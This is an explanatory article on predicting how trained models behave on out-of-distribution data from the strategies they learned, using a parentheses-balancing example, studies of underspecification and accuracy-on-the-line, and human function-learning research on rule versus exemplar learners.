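# Predicting How Trained Models Behave on New Kinds of Data from the Strategy They Learned

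## What would it mean to predict a model's behavior from its strategy?

The usual way to judge a machine-learning model is to measure how often it is right on new examples of the kind it was trained on. But two models with the same score can reach their answers in different ways, and the difference may show only when they meet data unlike their training data. Some researchers in interpretability, the study of what happens inside trained models, now ask whether they can predict a model's later behavior better from its method than from its score.

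A small task with parentheses shows what is at stake. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained 270 small models to read a string of opening and closing parentheses and answer True or False. Two rules could lie behind the right answers. Let $n$ be the length of the string, and let $o(j)$ and $c(j)$ be the numbers of opening and closing marks among its first $j$ marks. The rule EQUAL-COUNT gives True when

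$$o(n) = c(n),$$

that is, when the string has as many opening as closing marks, in any order. The rule NESTED gives True when that condition holds and, in addition,

$$o(j) \ge c(j) \quad \text{for every } j \text{ from } 1 \text{ to } n,$$

so that no prefix of the string (no stretch counted from its start) has more closing than opening marks.

In `(())`, the number of opening parentheses minus the number of closing ones, counted from the left, runs 1, 2, 1, 0. It never drops below zero and ends at zero, so both rules give True. For `(()` it runs 1, 2, 1, and both rules give False because it doesn't end at zero. For `())(` it runs 1, 0, −1, 0. EQUAL-COUNT gives True because the totals are equal, but NESTED gives False because the third parenthesis has no opening parenthesis to match. Every string that passes NESTED also passes EQUAL-COUNT, so the rules can disagree only in this direction.

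Now suppose the training data contain only strings like `(())` and `(()`, on which the rules agree. Every label fits EQUAL-COUNT and every label fits NESTED. A model that follows either rule makes no errors, and a million more strings of the same sort would not change that. A test on fresh strings from the same source is no help either, since the rules agree on those too. Only a string like `())(` can separate them, and the training data have none. (Li and colleagues used strings of even length only, so in their data something like `((()` plays the part of `(()`.)

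### Strategies, shortcuts and underspecification

A strategy is the rule, algorithm or set of cues that a model or person uses to get from input to answer. EQUAL-COUNT and NESTED are two strategies for the same task. Data of the same kind as the training data are in-distribution (ID), and data that differ systematically from the training data are out-of-distribution (OOD). A change from ID to OOD data is a distribution shift. A new input can still be ID, such as a balanced string that was not in the training data but is similar to strings that were. The string `())(` is OOD because the training data included no strings with equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses in the wrong order.

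Some strategies are shortcuts, meaning they rely on a cue that gives right answers on ID data but is not what the task is about. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes a toy example in which a simple network was trained to tell stars from moons. The stars were always at the top right or bottom left of the picture, and the moons were always in the other two corners. The network could have solved the task using shape, position, or the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller). It used position, so when the experimenters moved the shapes around, it did no better than chance. As the paper points out, whether a strategy is a shortcut depends on what people meant the task to be. EQUAL-COUNT is a shortcut if the task is to check nesting, but it is the correct strategy, and NESTED the wrong one, if the task is only to count the marks.

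A problem is underspecified when training data and accuracy support several strategies equally well. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes this from a more familiar failure, in which using the wrong cue improves a model's score on the training data. Its example of the familiar failure is a skin-lesion classifier that relied heavily on surgical ink, because doctors had drawn around the lesions they thought cancerous. Any model that scores as well as possible on such data has to use the ink, so identically trained models should share the fault. Under underspecification, nothing in the data favors one strategy over another, so something as arbitrary as the random seed, the number that fixes a model's starting weights or the order of its examples, can determine which strategy the model learns. Two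 models trained with the same recipe but different seeds can therefore behave differently on OOD data.

A person who knows about the ink can foresee the problem from the training data alone. But in the parentheses task, the training data isn't enough to predict what a model will do, so the forecaster has to examine the particular model.

Most of the language models researchers examine this way are transformers, which treat a text as a row of positions. An attention head is a transformer component that sets how much each position draws on each other position. For instance, a head at the end of a string might put most of its weight on the marks where closings outnumber openings, which would hint at NESTED. A circuit is the subset of a network's components and connections that produces a given behavior. To find out whether a part matters, researchers ablate it, which means they disable or flatten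 it and see how the model's answers change. Flattening a head means forcing it to give every earlier position the same weight.

Predicting a model's behavior here means forming a testable expectation about what will happen under stated conditions. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this scientific sense of "prediction" with the machine learning sense, which is usually just a model's output, such as the label True. "Forecast" is the safer word for the scientific sense because it avoids confusion between the two.

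### Three kinds of forecast

Researchers who forecast behavior from a model's internals do not all try to forecast the same thing, and the data they need differ accordingly.

A rule forecast is a prediction of which rule a model will apply to OOD data, made before the forecaster sees any such data. In the parentheses task, the forecaster looks at a model's attention while it reads ID strings and then names EQUAL-COUNT or NESTED. This requires access to the model's internals, some ID inputs and a list of candidate rules. Someone must also establish which attention patterns go with which rules, most directly by studying other models whose OOD behavior is already known. Anyone who correctly forecasts that a model will apply NESTED can then work out its answer to every string.

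A robustness ranking orders several models by how well they will cope with a shift. It need not name any rule. Its demands for data vary from method to method:

- Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers*, use only the model and ID data. They compute from these a single number, which they call a marker, and compare models by it.
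- Banerjee, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2026), in *Can Circuit Alignment Predict OOD Generalization?*, compare a model's circuits across domains, such as different styles of picture. Their method requires no data from the target domain, the one for which they want the ranking.
- Peng, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Inside-Out*, choose among models with the help of target data that have no labels. They also use such data after deployment, to monitor how one model copes with different shifts.

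All three groups forecast without target labels, but a method that uses unlabeled target data has some information about the shift. Its results are therefore not directly comparable with those of a method that uses only ID data.

An answer forecast predicts whether a model's answer to one particular input is right, so it cannot be made until that input exists. In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) start with ID examples for which they know whether the model answered correctly. They then run the model on a new, unlabeled input and check its causal variables, the intermediate quantities that, when changed, alter the output as a stated algorithm predicts. In the parentheses task, one such variable could be the number of opening parentheses so far minus the number of closing ones. An answer forecast can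 be used to withhold a doubtful answer, but not to predict how the model will treat data that nobody has collected yet.

The boundaries are not perfectly sharp. *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) sets up a competition on olympiad mathematics. The forecaster receives a problem, a model that solved it and a kind of alteration to the problem, and must decide whether the model will fail on most of the altered versions. This is close to an answer forecast, except that the forecaster has the original problem instead of the altered ones.

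### How to score a forecast

To illustrate the usual measures, suppose five models have learned the parentheses task. A researcher scores each one based on its attention patterns on ID strings, where higher scores suggest NESTED. She then tests all five on strings like `())(`.

| Model | Score from ID data | OOD strings labeled as NESTED requires | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 97% | NESTED |
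| B | 0.8 | 93% | NESTED |
| C | 0.6 | 12% | EQUAL-COUNT |
| D | 0.4 | 81% | NESTED |
| E | 0.1 | 4% | EQUAL-COUNT |

Say she forecasts NESTED for every model with a score above 0.7, which picks out A and B. Precision is the share of her NESTED forecasts that are right, here 2 of 2, or 1. Recall is the share of the actual NESTED models she caught, here 2 of 3, or 0.67, because she missed D. Both measures depend on the cut-off. If she lowers it to 0.5, she wrongly adds C, and precision falls to 0.67 while recall stays the same. At 0.3 she also catches D, so precision is 0.75 and recall is 1.

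AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case (here a NESTED model) has a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. Three NESTED models and two EQUAL-COUNT models make six pairs. The NESTED model has the higher score in every pair except D against C, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ordering gives 1.

These measures suit questions with two possible outcomes. For a robustness ranking the natural measure is rank correlation, which compares two orderings. The scores put the models in the order A, B, C, D, E, and the OOD results put them in the order A, B, D, C, E. Spearman's formula is

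$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)},$$

where $n$ is now the number of models and $d$ is the difference between a model's two ranks. Only C and D are out of place, by one rank each, so $\rho = 1 - 12/120 = 0.9$. A value of 1 means identical orderings, 0 no relation and −1 a complete reversal. The measure ignores the size of the gaps: A and B are nearly equal in the table and D and C are far apart, yet swapping either pair would cost the same.

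None of these numbers means much without a comparison to chance. The researcher's perfect precision is weaker evidence than it looks, because three of the five models follow NESTED. Picking models at random would give an expected precision of 0.6, and picking two at random would get both right 30% of the time.

The share of positive cases, 0.6 here, is the base rate, and it can make a score look better or worse than it is. *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot* (Saito and Rehmsmeier, 2015) compares two sets of 20 cases, one with 10 positives and the other with 5. The classifier has an accuracy of 0.6 on both sets. Its precision is 0.6 on the first and 0.33 on the second, where random picks would average 0.25. A forecaster who called every case in the second set negative would have an accuracy of 0.75 without knowing anything about the individual cases.

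A forecast from strategy takes work and access to the model's internals, so it should beat not only the base rate but also forecasts that are easier to make, called baseline predictors. The obvious one is ID accuracy, which Chou and colleagues treat as one more marker that others have to outperform. It is easy to beat in the parentheses task, because if every model is perfect on ID data, they all get the same score and the AUROC of ID accuracy is 0.5. The model's confidence, meaning the probability it assigns to its own output, and its training settings are harder to beat. For example, if models with one layer always count and models with two layers usually nest, a forecaster can do well by knowing only the number of layers.

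The mathematics competition shows how much the choice of baseline matters. Štefánik and colleagues trained a simple classifier on a model's internal representations for a sample of problems, and it was right about 58% of the time, against 50% for guessing. A classifier that used confidence signals from the model's written reasoning reached 69%. Results varied widely across test rounds, with spreads of 7.5 and 10 points, so the 58% is hardly distinguishable from chance. A new method that reached 65% would look good compared with guessing but would still do worse than the confidence baseline.

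### Circular forecasts

A strategy inferred from a model's OOD answers does not predict those answers. Suppose a researcher gives a model a thousand strings like `())(`, sees that it answers True to all of them, and concludes that its strategy is EQUAL-COUNT. If the researcher then uses that strategy to "predict" the same answers, the score will be excellent. The conclusion about the strategy may well be correct, but it only summarizes answers the researcher has already seen.

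Makin and Orban de Xivry (2019), in *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for*, describe the general error as circular analysis, or "double dipping", in which researchers use the same data first to define their groups and then to test them. In their example, neuroscientists find that a treatment has no overall effect on a population of neurons, but an effect appears when they split the neurons by their activity before the treatment. Noise alone can produce this result, because neurons that happened to fire little at the first measurement will tend to fire more at the second.

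With trained models, the circularity is often less obvious. A researcher might try fifty measures of attention, keep the one that best matches her models' OOD results, and then report how well it predicts those same results. She can avoid this by choosing the measure first and then testing it on models she didn't use to choose it. She may use other models' OOD answers to learn what a pattern means, but not those of the model whose behavior she wants to forecast. It is also legitimate to infer a strategy from half of a model's OOD answers and forecast the other half, but this is an easier problem because the forecaster has already seen how the model responds to the shift.

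Interpreting a component can be circular in the same way. Lee and colleagues imagine a translation model whose training data mention only male doctors, and a neuron inside it that activates for exactly those people. The neuron might respond to doctors or to men, and the training data are consistent with both. A researcher who commits to "doctors" makes a prediction about sentences with female doctors that could turn out to be wrong. If she instead chooses an interpretation to fit the model's translations of those sentences, she has explained the translations without predicting them.

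## When does accuracy on familiar data fail to predict behavior on new data?

The easiest way to forecast how well a model will do on out-of-distribution (OOD) data is to look at its in-distribution (ID) accuracy. This works very well for many image classifiers. But some models with nearly identical ID accuracy behave very differently on OOD data, and on some datasets the models with higher ID accuracy do worse. Forecasts based on a model's learned strategy are most useful in those cases.

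### Equal scores, different behavior

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned the language model BERT 100 times on the same task. Fine-tuning means training an already trained model further for a particular purpose. Every run started from the same BERT weights and used the same examples. The runs differed only in the order of the examples and in the starting weights of a small classifier on top of BERT.

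The task was natural language inference, in which a model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. The examples came from a large collection called MNLI. On 9,815 MNLI pairs that were not in the training data, every model scored between 83.6% and 84.8%, a spread not much wider than chance would produce on a test of that size. On average, any two models gave the same answer 93.1% of the time.

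McCoy and colleagues then tested the models on HANS, a set of sentence pairs built around three shortcuts:

- Lexical overlap means answering "entailment" whenever the premise contains all the words of the hypothesis. It fails when "The doctor visited the lawyer" is paired with "The lawyer visited the doctor".
- The subsequence shortcut accepts any unbroken stretch of the premise, such as "the actor danced" from "The doctor near the actor danced".
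- The constituent shortcut accepts any complete phrase or clause of the premise, such as "the artist slept" from "If the artist slept, the actor ran".

The models were nearly always right on pairs where the shortcuts give the right answer. The results below show their accuracy on pairs where the shortcuts fail, where guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Pairs on which the shortcut fails | Lowest of 100 models | Mean | Highest |
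|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap, all types | 5% | 28% | 55% |
| – subject and object swapped | 0% | 19% | 66% |
| – passive sentences | 0% | 1% | 4% |
| Subsequence | 1% | 5% | 14% |
| Constituent | 3% | 13% | 24% |

The worst model got every swapped pair wrong and the best got two thirds of them right, but a user could not have predicted this difference from their MNLI scores. Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, later found that these models form clusters in the space of possible weights, and that the clusters match different strategies. These strategies are less clear-cut than EQUAL-COUNT and NESTED, since even the best model was wrong on a third of the swapped pairs. All 100 models failed on passives, however, so anyone who had tested one of them could have predicted that the others would fail too.

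The designers of HANS wrote its pairs to defeat particular shortcuts, but underspecification can also matter under cruder shifts. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on the photo collection ImageNet, changing only the random seed. The models' mean ID accuracy was 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points, and random errors alone could explain differences that small. On heavily pixelated versions of the same photos, the mean was 19.7% and the standard deviation was 2.4 points, 24 times as large. When the brightness was changed instead, the mean was 60.7% and the standard deviation was only 0.3 points. D'Amour and colleagues could not distinguish the correlation between ID and OOD accuracy from zero for any of the corruptions they examined, though 50 models are too few to rule out a weak correlation.

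### Accuracy on the line

The best evidence that ID accuracy predicts OOD accuracy comes from a much wider range of models. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models, from old methods such as nearest neighbors to vision transformers, and plotted each model's OOD accuracy against its ID accuracy. On many datasets, the points lay almost exactly on a straight line.

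The relationship is most linear after a probit transform, which replaces an accuracy $p$ with $\Phi^{-1}(p)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. This stretches the ends of the scale, so going from 98% to 99% counts for more than going from 50% to 51%. Researchers usually report the fit as $R^2$, the share of the variation in OOD accuracy that the line accounts for. $R^2$ was 0.996 for 219 ImageNet models tested on ImageNet-V2, a new set of photos collected in the same way as the original. It was 0.990 for small pictures with artificial fog and 0.984 for satellite images from later years than the training images. Training a model for longer, changing its size or giving it more ID data moved it along the same line.

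The models lost accuracy on the new data, often a lot, but a forecaster who knew the line could predict the loss very well without looking inside any of the models.

This is compatible with what D'Amour and colleagues found, because $R^2$ depends on how much the models differ in ID accuracy. Suppose OOD accuracy follows a line except for deviations with a standard deviation of 2 points. If the models range from poor to excellent, the line might account for a standard deviation of 15 points, and $R^2$ is $15^2/(15^2+2^2)$, or 0.98. Among models with the same ID accuracy, the 2-point deviations are the only variation left, and ID accuracy explains none of it.

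Why should there be a line at all? Miller and colleagues give a simple mathematical case. There are two classes, $y = 1$ and $y = -1$, and each input is a list of $d$ numbers, normally distributed around $y\mu$ with standard deviation $\sigma$ in every direction. A linear classifier with weights $\theta$ answers with the sign of $\theta \cdot x$. Its ID accuracy satisfies

$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{ID}}) = \frac{\theta\cdot\mu}{\sigma\lVert\theta\rVert}.$$

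The shift changes $\mu$ to $\alpha\mu + \beta\Delta$, where $\Delta$ is a random direction of length 1, and multiplies $\sigma$ by $\gamma$. Substituting these into the same formula gives

$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{OOD}}) = \frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{ID}}) + \frac{\beta}{\gamma\sigma}\cdot\frac{\theta\cdot\Delta}{\lVert\theta\rVert}.$$

The first term is a line that all the classifiers share, and the second is each classifier's deviation from it. When $d$ is large, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any given $\theta$, so the deviation is on the order of $1/\sqrt{d}$.

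The argument depends on $\Delta$ being unrelated to the classifiers. If the shift instead runs along a direction that only some classifiers use, the second term is large for those and small for the others, and the classifiers no longer fall on a line. A shift that removes or reverses a shortcut has this effect. A close fit on one dataset therefore depends on the shift as well as the models, and doesn't guarantee a close fit on another dataset.

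### Forecasts from unlabeled data

Knowing that a line exists is enough to rank models, but forecasting a model's OOD accuracy also requires the line's slope and intercept. Measuring those directly requires labeled OOD data. Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, avoided the need for OOD labels by using agreement, the share of inputs on which two models give the same answer, whether or not that answer is right.

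They found that when accuracy lies on a line, agreement between pairs of neural networks does too, and that the two lines have nearly the same slope $a$ and intercept $b$:

$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{agr}_{\text{OOD}}) \approx a\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{agr}_{\text{ID}}) + b, \qquad \Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{OOD}}) \approx a\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{ID}}) + b.$$

To forecast OOD accuracy, one measures how often each pair of models agrees on ID data and on unlabeled OOD data, fits a line to those points, and applies its slope and intercept to each model's ID accuracy. On CIFAR-10.1, a remake of the CIFAR-10 image test set, the agreement line had a slope of 0.857 and an intercept of −0.205. For a model with an ID accuracy of 95%, $\Phi^{-1}(0.95)$ is 1.645, so the forecast is $\Phi(0.857 \times 1.645 - 0.205)$, or about 88.6%. The line fitted to the models' actual accuracies, with a slope of 0.842 and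 an intercept of −0.216, gives 87.9%.

A refined version also uses how often the model in question agrees with the others on the OOD data. Its average error was about 2 percentage points or less on seven of the eight datasets where the relation was strong, and 3.9 on the other. The error was about 5 percentage points on the two datasets where the relation was weak. If the agreement points don't fall on a line, the accuracy points probably don't either, so the method's estimates may be unreliable.

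HANS shows how agreement could still mislead, because models that share a shortcut make the same mistakes. None of the 100 BERT models got more than 4% of the passives right. Because there were only two possible answers, any two models must have agreed on at least 92% of the passives, which is about as often as they agreed on MNLI, where their accuracy was 84%.

Another kind of estimate uses a single model's confidence. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) call their method average thresholded confidence (ATC) in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*. ATC measures confidence by either the probability of the model's top answer or how concentrated its probabilities are. If a model gets 900 of 1,000 ID examples right, ATC sets a threshold so that 100 examples, the same as the number of errors, have a confidence below it. If 250 of 1,000 OOD examples fall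 below that threshold, ATC predicts an accuracy of 75%. In Baek and colleagues' comparison, ATC had a smaller error than the agreement method on ImageNet-V2 (1.1 points against 2.1) but a larger one on a dataset of tissue images (11.9 points against 5.5).

Garg and colleagues also proved that no such method can work for every shift. Without an assumption about how the labels relate to the new inputs, the unlabeled inputs don't determine the accuracy. In the parentheses task, for example, the answer True to `())(` is right if the task is to compare counts but wrong if it is to check nesting. The input, the answer and the model's confidence are the same in both cases, so any accuracy estimate computed from these alone must be wrong for at least one of the two tasks.

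### When the relation weakens or reverses

Miller and colleagues reported exceptions of their own. The clearest was Camelyon17, the dataset of tissue images, in which a model must detect tumors and the OOD images come from a hospital that supplied no training data. Among models with an ID accuracy of 95%, OOD accuracy ranged from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95%. Random noise added to pictures was another exception, with an $R^2$ of 0.44. When the researchers gave the noise the same correlations between pixels as the pictures, $R^2$ rose to 0.93, consistent with their mathematical account.

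On Camelyon17, the relation between ID and OOD accuracy can even be negative. In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) took ten networks trained on this dataset with different seeds and retrained only the last layer of each for one to ten passes through the data. Within nearly every network, OOD accuracy tended to fall as ID accuracy rose. The differences in ID accuracy were small, so they also trained sets of 24 classifiers with a penalty for relying on the same features, which produced a wider range of models. In these sets, OOD accuracy first rose with ID accuracy and then fell.

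The pattern disappeared when Teney and colleagues plotted only the models with ten passes of retraining, with all ten networks on one graph. The points formed a vertical line, with similar ID accuracies and scattered OOD accuracies. An earlier large study had reported the same kind of line, which suggests that some researchers found no reversals because of which models they compared. Teney and colleagues also found reversals, to varying degrees, on four of five other datasets.

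They attribute this to a cue that helps on ID data and misleads on OOD data. For example, if a kind of object usually appears against one background in the training pictures and another in the new ones, a model that relies more on the background will have higher ID accuracy and lower OOD accuracy. As with the surgical ink, the wrong strategy gets higher ID accuracy, so choosing the model with the best ID accuracy means discarding the one that would have done best on the new data.

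Wrong labels can also reverse the relation between ID and OOD accuracy. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, fine-tuned more than 400 classifiers on satellite images in which the region of the world was correlated with the label. When they added a lot of label noise and trained the models until they fit every label, including the wrong ones, higher ID accuracy went with lower OOD accuracy. The relation was positive with clean labels, and positive but weaker when the models had noisy labels but did not fit all of them, for example because training stopped early.

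To memorize a wrong label, a model has to use incidental features of that example. These do little harm on ID data, but a shift can move many of them at once, and the errors add up. Sanyal and colleagues proved a version of this for linear classifiers. Suppose a classifier uses $m$ irrelevant features with weights between $\tau$ and $M$ in size, and the average shift pushes against those weights with strength $\gamma$. If the classifier places an input in the positive class, the probability that the shift reverses its answer is at least $1 - e^{-\Gamma}$, where

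$$\Gamma = \frac{m\,(\tau\gamma - C/m)^2}{2\sigma^2M^2}.$$

Here $\sigma$ measures how variable the shift is, and $C$ is the highest score the classifier gives to any positive input. The result applies when $C$ is no more than $\tau\gamma m$. As $m$ grows, $\Gamma$ grows and a reversal becomes nearly certain. More data can make this worse, because at a fixed rate of label noise a larger dataset contains more wrong labels to memorize. In the paper's simulations with noisy labels, adding data raised ID accuracy and lowered OOD accuracy.

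In these experiments, a misleading cue without label noise did not reverse the relation, but Teney and colleagues found a reversal on Camelyon17 without adding label noise. The relation seems to reverse for more than one reason, so a forecaster can't rule out a reversal just by checking that the labels are clean.

### Evidence from 2025

The close fits reported in 2021 may have come partly from the choice of test data. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that many popular OOD benchmarks contain no shifts that make relying on a shortcut harmful. On such benchmarks, a model that uses shortcuts can still fit the linear relationship between accuracy on familiar data and accuracy on new data.

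Averaging can also hide failures. Suppose a better ID score goes with a gain of 10 points on 80% of the OOD examples and a loss of 10 points on the other 20%. Overall OOD accuracy still rises by 6 points. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces OODSelect, a method that searches for groups of OOD examples on which the usual relation between ID and OOD accuracy does not hold. Such a search could find groups by luck or just collect the hardest examples. The groups it found were coherent in meaning, which is some evidence against luck. As for the hardest examples, the researchers separated out those that models most often got wrong, according to MIT's *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*.

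ID accuracy is still a strong baseline predictor. *CNS-Bench* (2025), which tests image classifiers on gradually increasing changes to pictures, found that larger models lost less accuracy. But ID and OOD accuracy were correlated, and once the analysis controlled for ID accuracy, larger size no longer predicted higher OOD accuracy. In one family of models, the remaining correlation between size and OOD accuracy was −0.36. The larger models' robustness therefore reflected their ID accuracy rather than their size.

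Most of this evidence concerns image classifiers. For language models, *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025) starts from the observation that those with better ID performance are also likely to do better on OOD data. For each of two OOD test sets, it subtracts the performance predicted from ID results, then compares what remains across the two sets. Teney and colleagues point to earlier results showing that the relation can also reverse on language tasks. ID and OOD performance were negatively related on three natural language inference benchmarks with severe shifts, and positively related on question answering, where the shifts were milder. With large language models, it is also hard to decide what counts as ID data, because their training text covers so much. Miller and colleagues faced a smaller version of this problem with pretrained image models, and counted only the data for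 the task itself as ID.

### When accuracy is enough

ID accuracy is a good basis for choosing between models when their scores differ by clearly more than chance and the shift, such as a new batch of photographs, has no particular connection to a cue the models might use. It helps if the models have similar training histories. On a dataset of wildlife photos, Miller and colleagues found that models pretrained on ImageNet followed a different line relating ID to OOD accuracy than models trained from scratch. Chou and colleagues compared two sets of published weights for each of 20 image architectures, and in some cases the set with lower ID accuracy did better on new classes of object. If unlabeled OOD data are available, the agreement method can help show whether ID accuracy is a sensible guide, and it takes little extra work when several models are already at hand.

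Another measurement is needed when the models' scores are nearly equal, when the shift is likely to break a shortcut that some of them use, or when the question is which answers a model will get wrong. An accurate forecast that a model will get 88% of new inputs right doesn't show whether the other 12% are scattered or are all the passive sentences.

This also affects how to score forecasts based on a model's strategy. If the models differ widely in ID accuracy, a measure of their internals could predict OOD accuracy well just by tracking ID accuracy. A fairer test is to compare models with the same ID accuracy, or to subtract what ID accuracy already predicts and check whether the measure predicts the rest. *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* does this subtraction for pairs of test sets.

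## In people, does the way a task is learned predict transfer?

Like trained models, two students can make equally few mistakes on a task they have practiced and then do very differently on a new version of it. Psychologists use the term "transfer" for applying what was learned on one task or set of examples to another. One explanation for the difference in transfer is that some people are rule learners, who work out the regularity behind the examples, and others are exemplar learners, who memorize the examples. If so, how someone learned a task should help predict transfer even among people who learned it equally well.

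### The function-learning task

In *Extrapolation*, DeLosh, Busemeyer and McDaniel (1997) had 108 students learn a hidden relation between the lengths of two bars. On each trial, a bar on the screen showed an amount $x$ of an unknown substance, on a scale from 0 to 100. The student filled in a second bar, on a scale from 0 to 250, to predict how much arousal the substance would cause. A third bar then showed the right answer. Training lasted 200 trials, with $x$ always between 30 and 70. Afterwards the students made predictions for 45 new values of $x$ without feedback: 15 inside the trained range, 15 below it and 15 above it.

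For 36 of the students, the hidden function was

$$y = 210 - \frac{(x-50)^2}{12}.$$

This equals 210 when $x$ is 50 and about 177 when $x$ is 30 or 70, so every right answer in training was between 177 and 210. When $x$ is 10, it equals about 77. A student who has learned the curve should answer about 77, a length that never came up in training, whereas a student who has only memorized pairs of bars has to copy the nearest pair and should answer about 177.

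By the end of training, the 108 students' predictions were off by an average of 2.4 units, compared with 3.2 on new values inside the trained range. Outside that range, 29 of the 36 students trained on the curved function gave answers beyond those they had learned, at both the low and high ends. Five did so only at the low end, and two did so at neither. For neighboring values of $x$, those two gave nearly the same answer, one they had learned in training. All 36 fit clearly into one of these three groups. As DeLosh and colleagues point out, these differences would not have shown up in the training trials or on new values inside the trained range.

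The paper's modeling suggests that the 29 students may not have learned a rule during training. DeLosh and colleagues compared several computer models of the learners, two of which, ALM and EXAM, store associations between stimuli and responses in the same way. ALM can go only slightly beyond the responses it has learned, while EXAM uses the stored associations to extend a straight line past the trained range. With the same settings, the two fit the training data equally well, but EXAM came much closer to how people extrapolated. EXAM abstracts when it has to answer a new question, rather than during training. So a student who extrapolates well may have memorized the same pairs as everyone else and used them better at the test.

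McDaniel, Cahill and colleagues (2014), in *Individual differences in learning and transfer*, turned the task into a way of sorting people. They used a V-shaped function and a story about an organism from Mars that absorbs one element and releases another. Herzog and Goldwater (2025), in *Evidence for rule versus exemplar learning strategies as stable individual differences*, later used the same task, with the function

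$$y = \begin{cases} 229.2 - 2.197x & \text{if } x < 100\\ -210 + 2.197x & \text{if } x > 100.\end{cases}$$

In training, $x$ was an odd number between 80 and 120, so people saw only the bottom of the V. At $x = 140$, the right-hand arm of the V reaches about 98, but someone who copies the nearest memorized pair would answer about 51. To sort people, the researchers average each person's errors outside the trained range and compute a 95% confidence interval for that average. A person counts as a rule learner if the whole interval lies below 34.72, the average error a pure memorizer would have.

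Some people continue the pattern as a zigzag that changes direction every 20 units, so they would answer about 10 for an input of 140. This is underspecification in people, since the training pairs fit the zigzag as well as the V. In Herzog and Goldwater's sample, 43 people were exemplar learners and 28 were rule learners, 12 of whom had learned the zigzag. A researcher who measured only the distance from the V would have classified those 12 as exemplar learners.

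### Does learner type carry over to other tasks?

McDaniel and colleagues gave their participants unrelated categorization tasks over the following weeks. *Individual Differences in Function Learning* (Fadler, 2012), a doctoral thesis from the same laboratory, describes such tasks from a then unpublished version of the work. In one, people learned to sort imaginary animals into two categories. The test included a near-twin of each training animal, with one feature changed, and for half of the twins the change moved the animal into the other category. Exemplar learners who had mastered the training animals tended to put each twin in the same category as the original, which was wrong half the time. Rule learners did about equally well on both kinds of twin.

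Another task used fictitious machines called morkels and krenshaws. A morkel's features made sense together and a krenshaw's did not (for example, a krenshaw might roll on wheels in water), but nobody told the participants this. In the published version, the rule learners did well on a new categorization task after this kind of training, and the exemplar learners did not.

Two tasks are weak evidence for a stable trait, so Herzog and Goldwater gave 96 people recruited online five strategy tasks: function learning, sorting pairs of shapes, sorting nonsense words, predicting allergic reactions to foods and combinations of foods, and matching objects between two pictures. A statistical analysis found a single component shared by the strategy tasks, though the allergy task fitted it poorly. The correlations between individual tasks were modest. Function learning correlated at 0.40 with the shape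 task, 0.32 with the nonsense words and 0.31 with the pictures. Even at 0.40, two measures share only about 16% of their variation, so a forecast for one person from one task would often be wrong.

The proportion of exemplar learners also differed between tasks, with 60 of 80 people on the nonsense words and 46 of 82 on the shapes. A person's tendency may be fairly stable relative to other people's even if the task has a large effect on how they learn.

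### Learner type and biology exams

The best evidence that learner type matters outside the laboratory comes from two introductory biology courses at an American university. McDaniel, Cahill and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Introductory Biology*, had the students do the function-learning task online, this time with a function shaped like an upside-down V. Before each of four midterm exams, the instructors and a colleague agreed on how similar each question was to what students had already seen. Retention questions were very similar to material from class or homework. Transfer questions required students to apply what they had learned to problems that could look quite unfamiliar. The analysis left out the questions in between.

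The 46 rule learners (the paper calls them abstraction learners) and the 21 exemplar learners did almost equally well on retention questions, with 83% and 81% correct. On transfer questions, the rule learners got 82% right and the exemplar learners 68%. The retention scores alone gave no reason to expect this gap, much as the BERT models' MNLI scores gave no reason to expect them to differ on new data.

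The gap on transfer questions remained after the researchers controlled for two measures of general ability, the obvious alternative explanation. These were scores on the ACT, an American college admission test, and on Raven's matrices, a set of visual puzzles that measures reasoning. The two groups did not differ significantly on either. Learner type related differently to transfer than to retention, and this difference had an effect size of 0.21, measured by partial eta squared, the share of the remaining variation that an effect accounts for. The corresponding figure for the ACT was 0.06. The figure for learner type fell to 0.14 when the analysis also included Raven's scores. Learner type therefore added some predictive information beyond ACT scores, which universities already have.

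The result has important limitations. On the first exam, the two types did not differ significantly even on transfer questions, although with only 21 exemplar learners the researchers could easily have missed a real difference. They also did not measure how much biology the students knew beforehand. Another 88 students, more than half of those who did the task, did not learn the function well enough to be classified as either type. Two thirds of these students showed signs of low effort, such as answering in under 2.5 seconds on average, compared with 7.5% of the students who learned the function.

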